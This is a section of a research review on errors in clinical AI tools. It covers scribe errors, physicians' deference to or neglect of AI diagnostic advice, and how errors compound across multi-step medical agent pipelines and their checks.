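Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand, covering five patients, and found six unsupported. Two of the six were true but lacked a proper citation. None was entirely invented, and the main problems were outdated information and symptoms listed in the wrong category. Links can't reliably expose outdated information, because a link to an outdated note opens a genuine passage that agrees with the claim. A reader who clicks on it may become more confident in the error.

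| Error | What the link opens | What the reader still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented diagnosis | Nothing, or a note that doesn't mention it | Click and read |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | A note containing the abbreviation | Know what its writer meant |
| Outdated dose | A genuine older note | Look for a newer one |
| Missing allergy | There is no link, because there is no sentence | Search the record |

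Links therefore help most with unsupported additions, which clinicians in the paediatric trial already caught fairly well. They should help somewhat with abbreviations, because the reader can at least see the abbreviation as originally written, but only if something prompts the reader to click.

### Planted and natural errors

Biro and colleagues chose the errors in their drafts, whereas the paediatric trial and the Seoul audit counted errors that a model had made on its own. When researchers plant the errors, they know how many there are to catch, so they can calculate the share that doctors find. Every doctor sees the same errors, and researchers can include dangerous ones that would take thousands of real drafts to collect. However, the catch rate depends heavily on which errors they choose. Four obvious errors would have produced a much higher rate than four subtle ones, and either set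 might not resemble the errors that a real product makes.

Realistic omissions are especially hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of the attempts failed the team's checks, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. Planted omissions also tend to remove a fact completely, while a real note may leave a detail out of the drug list but include it in the plan.

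Natural errors come in realistic kinds and proportions, but an auditor has to find them first. If the auditor misses the same plausible errors as the clinicians, those errors are left out of the denominator and the catch rate looks too high. The denominator also depends on the auditor's strictness, which greatly affected the error counts in Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes. Suppose a set of drafts contains 10 errors that could change care and 40 trivial ones, and clinicians correct 8 of the important errors and 4 of the trivial ones. Their catch rate is 80% if the auditor counts only the important errors and 24% if the auditor counts all of them.

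The earlier illustration with 100,000 notes a year assumed that reviewers miss 30% of serious errors, which left 150 notes with an error that somebody acted on. If reviewers missed two-thirds, as Biro and colleagues' physicians did, there would be about 333 such notes. Four planted errors in messages are too few to justify using that figure for clinical notes, but they suggest that 30% may be too low.

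## Experiments on deference to AI advice

Asking an AI tool for a diagnosis differs from checking an AI draft for errors, because the doctor has to decide whether to follow the tool's judgement or their own. Experiments have found many cases of doctors accepting bad advice and many of doctors rejecting good advice.

### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People may act on wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. For example, if software that checks for dangerous drug combinations flags a safe one, a pharmacist might cancel a drug the patient needs. If the software misses a dangerous combination, the pharmacist might overlook it too, even though they would normally have caught it. Almost all the experiments below tested wrong advice, so they provide little evidence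 about the second form, which is the main risk when a record summary leaves out an allergy.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in the use of clinical decision aids, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained the bias as a result of people giving less attention to a task that a machine seems to be handling.

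In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
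| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The drop overstates the effect of wrong advice, though, because correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column.

### When deferring is the better policy

Someone who follows wrong advice isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a doctor and an AI tool each diagnose the same 100 patients, with these invented results:

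| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right | 70 | 5 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 5 |

The doctor alone gets 75 right, and a doctor who always follows the AI gets 90. A doctor who rejects four of the five harmful suggestions but also six of the 20 helpful ones gets 70 + 4 + 14 = 88. This doctor is quite good at telling right advice from wrong, but would still do slightly better by always following the AI.

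The answer changes if the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right when it disagrees with the doctor, *W* the harm from following wrong advice and *R* the harm from rejecting right advice. Following the advice does less harm on average when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *R*)

Here *p* is 20/25, or 80%. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50% and the doctor should defer. But suppose the AI advises sending home a patient with chest pain whom the doctor wants to keep for a blood test. Following the advice could kill the patient if it is wrong, whereas rejecting it if it is right would waste a few hours. If *W* is only ten times *R*, the threshold is 91%, so the doctor should order the test. Often the doctor can also spend two minutes checking the advice.

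The value of *p* must fit the specific case. A tool that is usually right about common infections may be wrong half the time about a small child on dialysis.

Deference becomes bias when people disregard evidence against the advice. *Doctors continued to trust mistaken AI prompts despite recovery data* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute that tested this directly. The 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an unproven drug after an AI system had classified each patient as more or less likely to respond. They then learned whether the patient recovered. Physicians often kept following the classification when the outcomes showed it was wrong, and in one of the experiments they failed to notice that the drug had no effect. Most other experiments measure only wrong answers, so they can't distinguish bias from reasonable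 trust in advice that turned out to be wrong. Dratsch's radiologists, for example, had some reason to trust the AI because they had just seen it make ten correct suggestions in a row.

### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Pakistan tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians who have learned about AI's weaknesses. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training, which covered what models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who didn't know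 which group each participant was in, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Simple gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

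The 14-point difference comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores. Simple subtraction gives 11.6 points. The two figures would normally be close in a large trial, but with 22 physicians in each group, chance differences between the groups can shift the result by a few points. Both figures show a difference in the same direction, and the confidence interval excludes zero by a wide margin.

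The effect on the altered cases was probably about twice the average, because the average includes three cases in which both groups had the same correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three altered cases was about 23 points, or 28 after adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the adjusted gap on the altered cases was around 40 points among those who did.

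Not all of that gap is deference. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice. If physicians working alone would score 70% on a case and right advice lifts them to 85%, physicians who ignored wrong advice would still score 15 points below the other group. The trial needed a third group with no AI to separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of right advice.

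*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how much a control group can matter. (The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.) Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Hard cases evidently mislead people and machines in similar ways, so most of the apparent deference would have happened anyway. The remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance.

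The error rate in the Pakistani trial was also artificial. If a real tool gave bad advice in 10% of cases and lowered physicians' scores by 28 points in those cases, their average score would fall by only 2.8 points. But each error might do more damage than in the trial if rare errors make physicians less vigilant, as Biro and colleagues suggest. Every participant had the 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that the training didn't prevent the problem, but not whether it helped.

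### A warning beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. This time, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, as a warning.

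According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light's color depends on the average of three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

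The group with the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is encouraging, but the true gain could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. The physicians saw both parts together, so it isn't clear whether the traffic light was needed. The gain also can't be measured against the 14-point loss in the first trial, because that trial used a different model and compared different groups.

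An average over six cases can't show what happens when the light is wrong, for example when it makes bad advice look reliable. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and the three models rate a wrong recommendation at 95%, 95% and 55%. The average is 82%, so the light is orange, and the physician doesn't see that one model gave a much lower rating.

Such misses are probably more common in practice than in the trial. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was judging advice from ChatGPT-5.1. It might well detect errors the researchers had planted, but a model is more likely to approve a mistake it made itself. The other two raters may make the same mistake, since Allaf and Ozcan found that models tended to make serious errors on the same questions.

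The light can also cast doubt on good advice. Imagine that it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. For every 1,000 recommendations:

| | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in ten is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red lights on wrong advice | 400 | 80 |
| Red lights on right advice | 50 | 90 |
| Share of red lights that are false alarms | 11% | 53% |
| Wrong advice without a red light | 100 | 20 |

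The same warning light that is nearly always right in a trial would usually be wrong with a tool that made fewer errors. Physicians might then ignore the light, or reject good advice because of it. A useful follow-up would randomise the light's colour separately from the quality of the advice, so that some physicians see a reassuring colour beside an error.

### Patients and other lay readers

Patients have less medical knowledge than clinicians with which to check the advice. In one experiment, 300 people rated answers to medical questions and could not reliably tell which a doctor had written and which an AI had generated. They found the AI answers that physicians had classed as low-accuracy about as trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow potentially harmful advice in them or seek unnecessary medical care. People's stated intentions only roughly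 predict what they do when ill, but the ratings suggest that lay readers can't detect a bad answer from the quality of the writing.

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared how 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI system and various explanations of its diagnoses. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations improve lay people's overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). This threshold doesn't account for some wrong diagnoses doing more harm than others.

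The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied a wrong verdict. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu proposes that experts test an explanation against what they know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence. This fits the mammogram results, although even the experts in that experiment were badly misled. Those radiologists saw only a category, with no reasoning to test, which might account for some of the difference.

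### Ignoring correct advice

The opposite failure first drew wide attention with a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The trial gave 50 American physicians up to six vignettes and let half of them use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

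The physicians wrote their own prompts, while the researchers wrote the prompts when the model worked alone, so the physicians may have received worse answers. The result is therefore not direct evidence that doctors ignore good advice, though people often cite it as proof.

A later trial supports that explanation in part. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same vignettes with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the clinician's and comment on each one. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's view, and 85% when they saw the AI's view first. The AI alone scored about 90%, though its lead over the assisted clinicians could be due to chance. Presenting the advice better therefore closed much of the gap. Among clinicians who answered first, scores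 for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view, but fell in 12.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct measure of both failures. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, and could then change their answers. The study's counts show how the physicians would have done under other policies.

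| Policy | Correct answers out of 736 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians' first answers | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians' final answers | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always accepting the tool's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| Always choosing correctly between the two | 692 | 94.0% |

Physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions in which they were wrong and the tool was right. They gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions in which they were right and the tool was wrong. Ignoring good advice therefore led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting bad advice. The conditions favoured the tool, since the questions came from exams and the researchers used only those for which the tool had found enough material. With a real patient, the physician may know things the tool doesn't.

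The rate of harmful changes depends heavily on which decisions are counted. The 17 harmful changes are 2.3% of all decisions but 35% of those in which bad advice could have caused one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images, reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 harmful reversals in 560 assessments. The experts may have had no chance to make this mistake in most of those assessments, because it requires a correct first estimate and wrong advice. The AI also prompted 29 helpful reversals. Time pressure didn't make harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

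Medical Economics attributes the neglect of good advice partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override software even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. If some experienced doctors resist all advice, that might explain why experienced doctors are better at resisting bad advice. To settle this, a trial would have to report how often doctors at each level of experience follow bad advice and reject good advice.

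### What makes advice persuasive

Citations can make physicians follow advice whether it is right or wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, participants rated whether each source supported the tool's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

| | Physician judged that a source supported the answer | No source seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted the tool's right answer when wrong themselves | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
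| Kept their own right answer when the tool was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is alarming because no source can establish a wrong answer. The physicians apparently took a passage about the right disease as proof. But the row covers 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomize the citations. A physician who already found the tool's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the rating could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that clinicians will catch errors if they can see the source. These physicians had to read and rate every passage, which is more than a busy doctor would do.

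The evidence on showing clinicians an AI's reasoning is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, either without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
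| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors, but the last column gives this little support, since radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain may reflect better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the team compared only cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, the benefit was no longer significant. The high figure for ranked lists is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one idea too early, but it comes from only seven cases, some of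 which may have misled radiologists even without the model's advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased advice in an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

In Xu and colleagues' study, both physicians and lay people deferred more when they saw the AI's verdict before forming their own. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the AI first did at least as well as the others, and 8.9 points better on the diagnosis and next steps. The two results can be consistent, because the AI in that trial was usually right and extra deference would have raised scores. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer first is a sensible protection against an unreliable tool, but it may worsen their decisions when the tool is usually right.

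Answering first has another drawback if the clinician types the answer into the tool, because the AI may repeat it. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in the prompt and 3% when they weren't. Doctors who want an independent second opinion should therefore leave their own diagnoses out of the prompt.

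People worry most about fluent, confident wording, but there is the least direct evidence for its effect on deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it. A test would have to give physicians the same wrong advice in both confident and hesitant wording. Whether the advice is labeled as coming from an AI or a human may matter less than expected. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine specialists adopted recommendations at almost the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human colleague. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a consultant.

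Effort also affects how much people defer to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when each correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. A tool that lets a doctor accept advice with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it would also encourage deference.

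Malpractice law could add to the pressure on doctors to follow AI advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who is fairly sure that the advice is wrong might then follow it anyway to reduce their own legal risk, which would be bad for the patient.

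## How errors build up when AI agents work in steps

When an agent works in steps, each output usually goes to more software, which tends to treat it as correct. Small error rates can then add up, and a false statement can become harder to recognise as it passes through later steps.

### From a false history to a drafted order

Suppose the scribe has again added type 2 diabetes to the history of the woman with arthritis, and her doctor has signed the note. Before her next appointment, an agent summarises her record, suggests treatment and drafts orders for a doctor to approve. (This case is made up too.)

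| Step | What it works from | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scribe's note | A consultation in which nobody mentioned diabetes | Past history: type 2 diabetes |
| Record summary | The signed note, and a drug list with no diabetes drugs | Type 2 diabetes, managed by diet |
| Treatment suggestion | The summary | Diabetes without drug treatment: start metformin |
| Drafted order | The suggestion | Metformin 500 mg once daily for type 2 diabetes |

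The empty drug list was the best clue that she doesn't have diabetes, but "managed by diet" gives a false reason for it being empty. Models do invent reasons like this. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, for example, one summary attributed a metformin increase to worsening diabetes. Each later step accurately follows its source, and 500 mg is a normal starting dose, so a pharmacist who saw only the order would find nothing wrong with it.

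A doctor who questions the diagnosis can trace it only to a note that a colleague signed, and nothing in the note marks the line as the software's addition. If the clinic has deleted the recording, someone would have to ask the patient or test her blood to check the diagnosis. Metformin would probably do her little harm, as it rarely causes dangerously low blood sugar on its own. But gliclazide, another diabetes drug, can do so, and a doctor might also hesitate to give her steroids for an arthritis flare because they raise blood sugar.

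Some developers design later steps to rely on the first one. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose first step turns the case into a fixed set of facts, which later steps treat as "the only source of patient truth". The rule is meant to stop later steps from inventing patient history, and it should help when the facts are right. If one of those facts is wrong, however, the later steps have no independent account of the patient to correct it with. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review, adds that such errors are hard to reconstruct afterwards, and that responsibility is hard to assign when no single agent controls the final recommendation.

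An agent can also make mistakes after retrieving the right information. In a test described in *PhysicianBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the treatment of a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the body still makes the hormone aldosterone. The agent found the relevant records but took a high level of another hormone, renin, as evidence of primary adrenal insufficiency, in which aldosterone is usually lacking. It then recommended fludrocortisone, which acts like aldosterone. The drug would have been reasonable if she had primary adrenal insufficiency, but she didn't need it, and it can cause high blood pressure and fluid overload.

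### The arithmetic of many steps

If each step has the same chance *e* of introducing an error, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

This is the formula used earlier for false sentences in a note. The last column below shows the results with a check after every step that catches and corrects 80% of errors, which cuts the error rate per step from 2% to 0.4%.

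| Steps | Chance of an error at 2% per step | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 8% |
| 50 | 64% | 18% |

To keep the chance of any error in 20 steps below 1%, each step would have to go wrong less than once in about 2,000 times.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of a flawless run falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance drops below half at step 35, and at 99%, at step 69. A modest improvement in a model can therefore matter a great deal to an agent, because halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete.

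Reviews of medical agents often describe the danger of compounding errors without measuring it. *AI agents in clinical practice* warns that errors can compound before a person intervenes, and cites a 28.6% hallucination rate for GPT-4 to illustrate how weak the underlying models are. That figure appears to be the share of references GPT-4 invented in Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli's test, so it can't be used as the error rate of a clinical step.

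The timing of checks probably matters in practice, because a false statement changes form as it passes through later steps, but the formula ignores timing. Under the formula, a single check at the end that caught 80% of all errors would give the same 8% after 20 steps, because each error would still have a one in five chance of being missed.

### Why late checks catch less

The most direct measurement comes from finance. For *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to answer questions about company accounts. One extracted figures, one calculated changes and ratios, one wrote a report and one reviewed it. After the first step, they altered 346 figures across 140 questions. In their example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The next agent calculates a yearly rise from the wrong figure, the writing agent attributes the rise to supply problems,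 and the reviewing agent, which has no access to the accounts, approves the report.

They then tried two ways of detecting the altered figures at each stage. GPT-4o checked for suspicious claims without access to the accounts, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Stage | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by number matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figures extracted | 72.0% | 91.9% |
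| Changes and ratios calculated | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Report written | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Report reviewed | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the loss happened when the agents turned figures into calculations and then into prose. The clinical equivalent would be the step from "type 2 diabetes" to an order for metformin, where a checker has to question the reason for giving the drug as well as the dose. There is no comparable measurement here for clinical text, and Singh and Pawar expect the rates to differ in medicine.

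In a further experiment, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report with no check, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check after each handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether there are any. But the final check could only flag errors, while the earlier ones passed corrections to the next agent, so the comparison exaggerates the value of timing. The falling detection rates are better evidence, and they suggest that a final check able to make corrections would still catch more than half of the errors, though fewer than an early one.

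In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed the false figure but the next agent didn't replace it with the right one. The same failure in a patient's summary would leave the dose missing instead of wrong.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

The 8% figure assumes that the check is equally likely to catch every error. Repeating the check won't help with a kind of error it can't detect. In the finance experiment, the check after the first step flagged 75.4% of the false figures, and two more checks of the same design raised the total only to 76.9%. If the second check alone had caught half of what the first missed, the total would have been about 88%.

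Using a different model to check for errors helps less than one might hope, because models often miss the same ones. Singh and Pawar also had several models look for the false figures right after the first step. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. The two had 45 misses in common, when about 23 would be expected if their misses were unrelated. Gemini and Qwen3.5, the best of the models, had 30 misses in common, when about 12 would be expected.

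These models come from different companies, so a shared origin probably doesn't explain all of the overlap. Some of the false figures were plausible and, as with the false diabetes, no model can reject them without more information. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors should let through 4%, but if the errors they miss overlap as much as Gemini's and DeepSeek's did, they let through about 8%. A second model that can see the patient's blood results would probably be more useful than a third and fourth without them.

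### Errors that lead to more errors

Models can also become less accurate after making a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that has no medical content and needs no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

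To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better, but not past errors. A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

This effect begins only after the first error, so it doesn't change the 33% in the table. It increases the average number of errors in runs that already have one. Suppose the error rate is 2% per step until the first error and 6% after it. Over 20 steps, runs with at least one error would then average 1.6 errors, up from 1.2 if the rate stayed at 2%.

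Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which also reduces errors in single answers, didn't show the effect. For models that don't reason this way, removing earlier turns from their view helped, but telling them to verify their own answers helped only partly. Many current products use reasoning models, so this mechanism may matter less than it did.

A reasoning model can still carry an earlier error forward. Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so a model that correctly added 12 to a wrong total got credit for that turn. A clinical agent could likewise carry forward a mistaken diagnosis of diabetes and correctly follow the guidelines for a disease the patient doesn't have.

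### Errors that fade or make no difference

Some errors disappear without any check. About 39% of the false figures in the finance experiment did so before the final report. Other errors remain but don't affect the patient's care. If each step has a 2% chance of an error, and only a fifth of errors could change care, the chance of an important error in 20 steps is about 8% without checking.

The best medical evidence on how these errors build up comes from Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*. They ran three versions of OpenManus, an agent system built on Meta's Llama-4, through 414 simulated consultations in which another model played the patient. They counted two kinds of hallucination. The agent either asked the patient a question and then assumed an answer the patient hadn't given, or made up the result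 of a test it had never requested. A filter, also built on Llama-4, was meant to keep these hallucinations out of what the agent told the patient.

| Version | Hallucinations | Blocked | Consultations with an unblocked one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1,516 | 73% | 69% |
| Instructed to act as a physician's assistant | 1,032 | 81% | 37% |
| Also encouraged to use tools | 986 | 83% | 35% |

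The paper's abstract gives 89.9% as the share of hallucinations filtered, but this compares those left in the last version with all those the original version produced, so it includes the effect of better instructions as well as the filter. Within each version, the filter blocked between 73% and 83%, so 80% is a fair assumption for the arithmetic. The assumed error rate of 2% per step looks optimistic for this system, since even the last version hallucinated about once for every four exchanges with the patient. Newer models may do much better.

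Yet the agents' diagnoses were not significantly less accurate in consultations with an unblocked hallucination. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hallucinations may have prompted the agent to gather more information. A simpler explanation is that the agents got only 24% to 60% of diagnoses right, and when so many are wrong for other reasons, the effect of one invented test result is hard to detect. The paper counts every unblocked hallucination as having affected the diagnosis by definition, without showing that the diagnosis would otherwise have been different.

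### Agents that confer

Some medical systems give several agents roles such as cardiologist and radiologist and have them discuss a case, so in principle one agent could catch another's mistake. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 runs of six such systems on medical questions, some with images. An automated auditor found unsupported observations in 16.63% of the runs. These observations usually appeared when an agent first read the case, and often remained in later rounds. In one run, an agent mistook the label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp and the image for an operation in progress, and the discussion that followed built on these errors.

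Although the agents discussed a great deal, in 98.42% of runs at least one repeated its first view without going back to the evidence. In 28.76% of runs, the final answer was based partly on an agent's role when it should have been based on the evidence. This happened in 35.30% of first attempts to combine the agents' views and 68.75% of third attempts. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a bias that strengthens with each round. They may be right, but third attempts are presumably more common when the agents can't agree, so the higher figure may reflect harder cases.

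The auditor also made mistakes in recognising hallucinations. Medical experts reviewed 20 runs that it had flagged for hallucinations and 20 that it had cleared. The published score implies that they upheld 13 of the flags and found hallucinations in two of the cleared runs, so the true rate could be noticeably above or below 16.63%. Suppression of a correct minority view was less common, at 5.11%. Compared with one model working alone, the teams improved accuracy in some settings, but many scored lower where the single model was already strong.

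The arrangement of the agents also affects the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, none of them medical. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, and teams whose members worked separately failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times the single-agent rate. The paper also reports that teams of separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in mistakes.

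The kind of task mattered more. A coordinated team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can research costs and revenue at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Reading a record, choosing a treatment and drafting an order must also happen in order, so extra agents may not help there.

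### A stepwise system on a Stanford ward

The strongest counter-evidence comes from real patients on a 24-bed hospital unit, where 11 doctors tried MedAgentBrief for ten weeks in 2025. Stanford researchers built the system on Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize hospital stays. Each night, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, it drafted a summary from the patient's admission history and latest note, revised the draft using the other notes in date order, then cross-checked it and added citations. Doctors could use, edit or ignore the result, and they used it for 57% of 384 discharges.

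In their feedback on 100 summaries, they reported hallucinations in 2, inaccuracies in 20 and omissions in 25. They judged that 88 summaries had no potential for harm and that none was likely to cause severe harm. These results are far better than a simple reading of the compounding formula might suggest. The formula treats every step as another chance for error, but the last step here was meant to remove errors. The chain was also short, started from notes that doctors had signed, and ended with a doctor who knew the patient.

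The 2% figure may be too low. Doctors counted inaccuracies separately, and a broader definition of hallucination would include many of them, which could raise the share of affected summaries to about 20%. Doctors also gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't, so the sample probably under-represents summaries they rejected as poor. Finally, two in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

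Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the only summary that a doctor thought likely to cause moderate harm. It recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk. Still, an agent that used it to plan treatment might mistake the preventive drug for the end of the old course and suggest stopping it.

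epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that some omissions had simple causes, such as events after the overnight draft or laboratory results stored outside the notes. Others concerned doubt about the diagnosis, and TechTarget quotes the study as finding "incomplete conveyance of diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses". A doctor who has been treating the patient can put the doubt back, but a later step can't if it receives "pneumonia" where the notes had "possible pneumonia".

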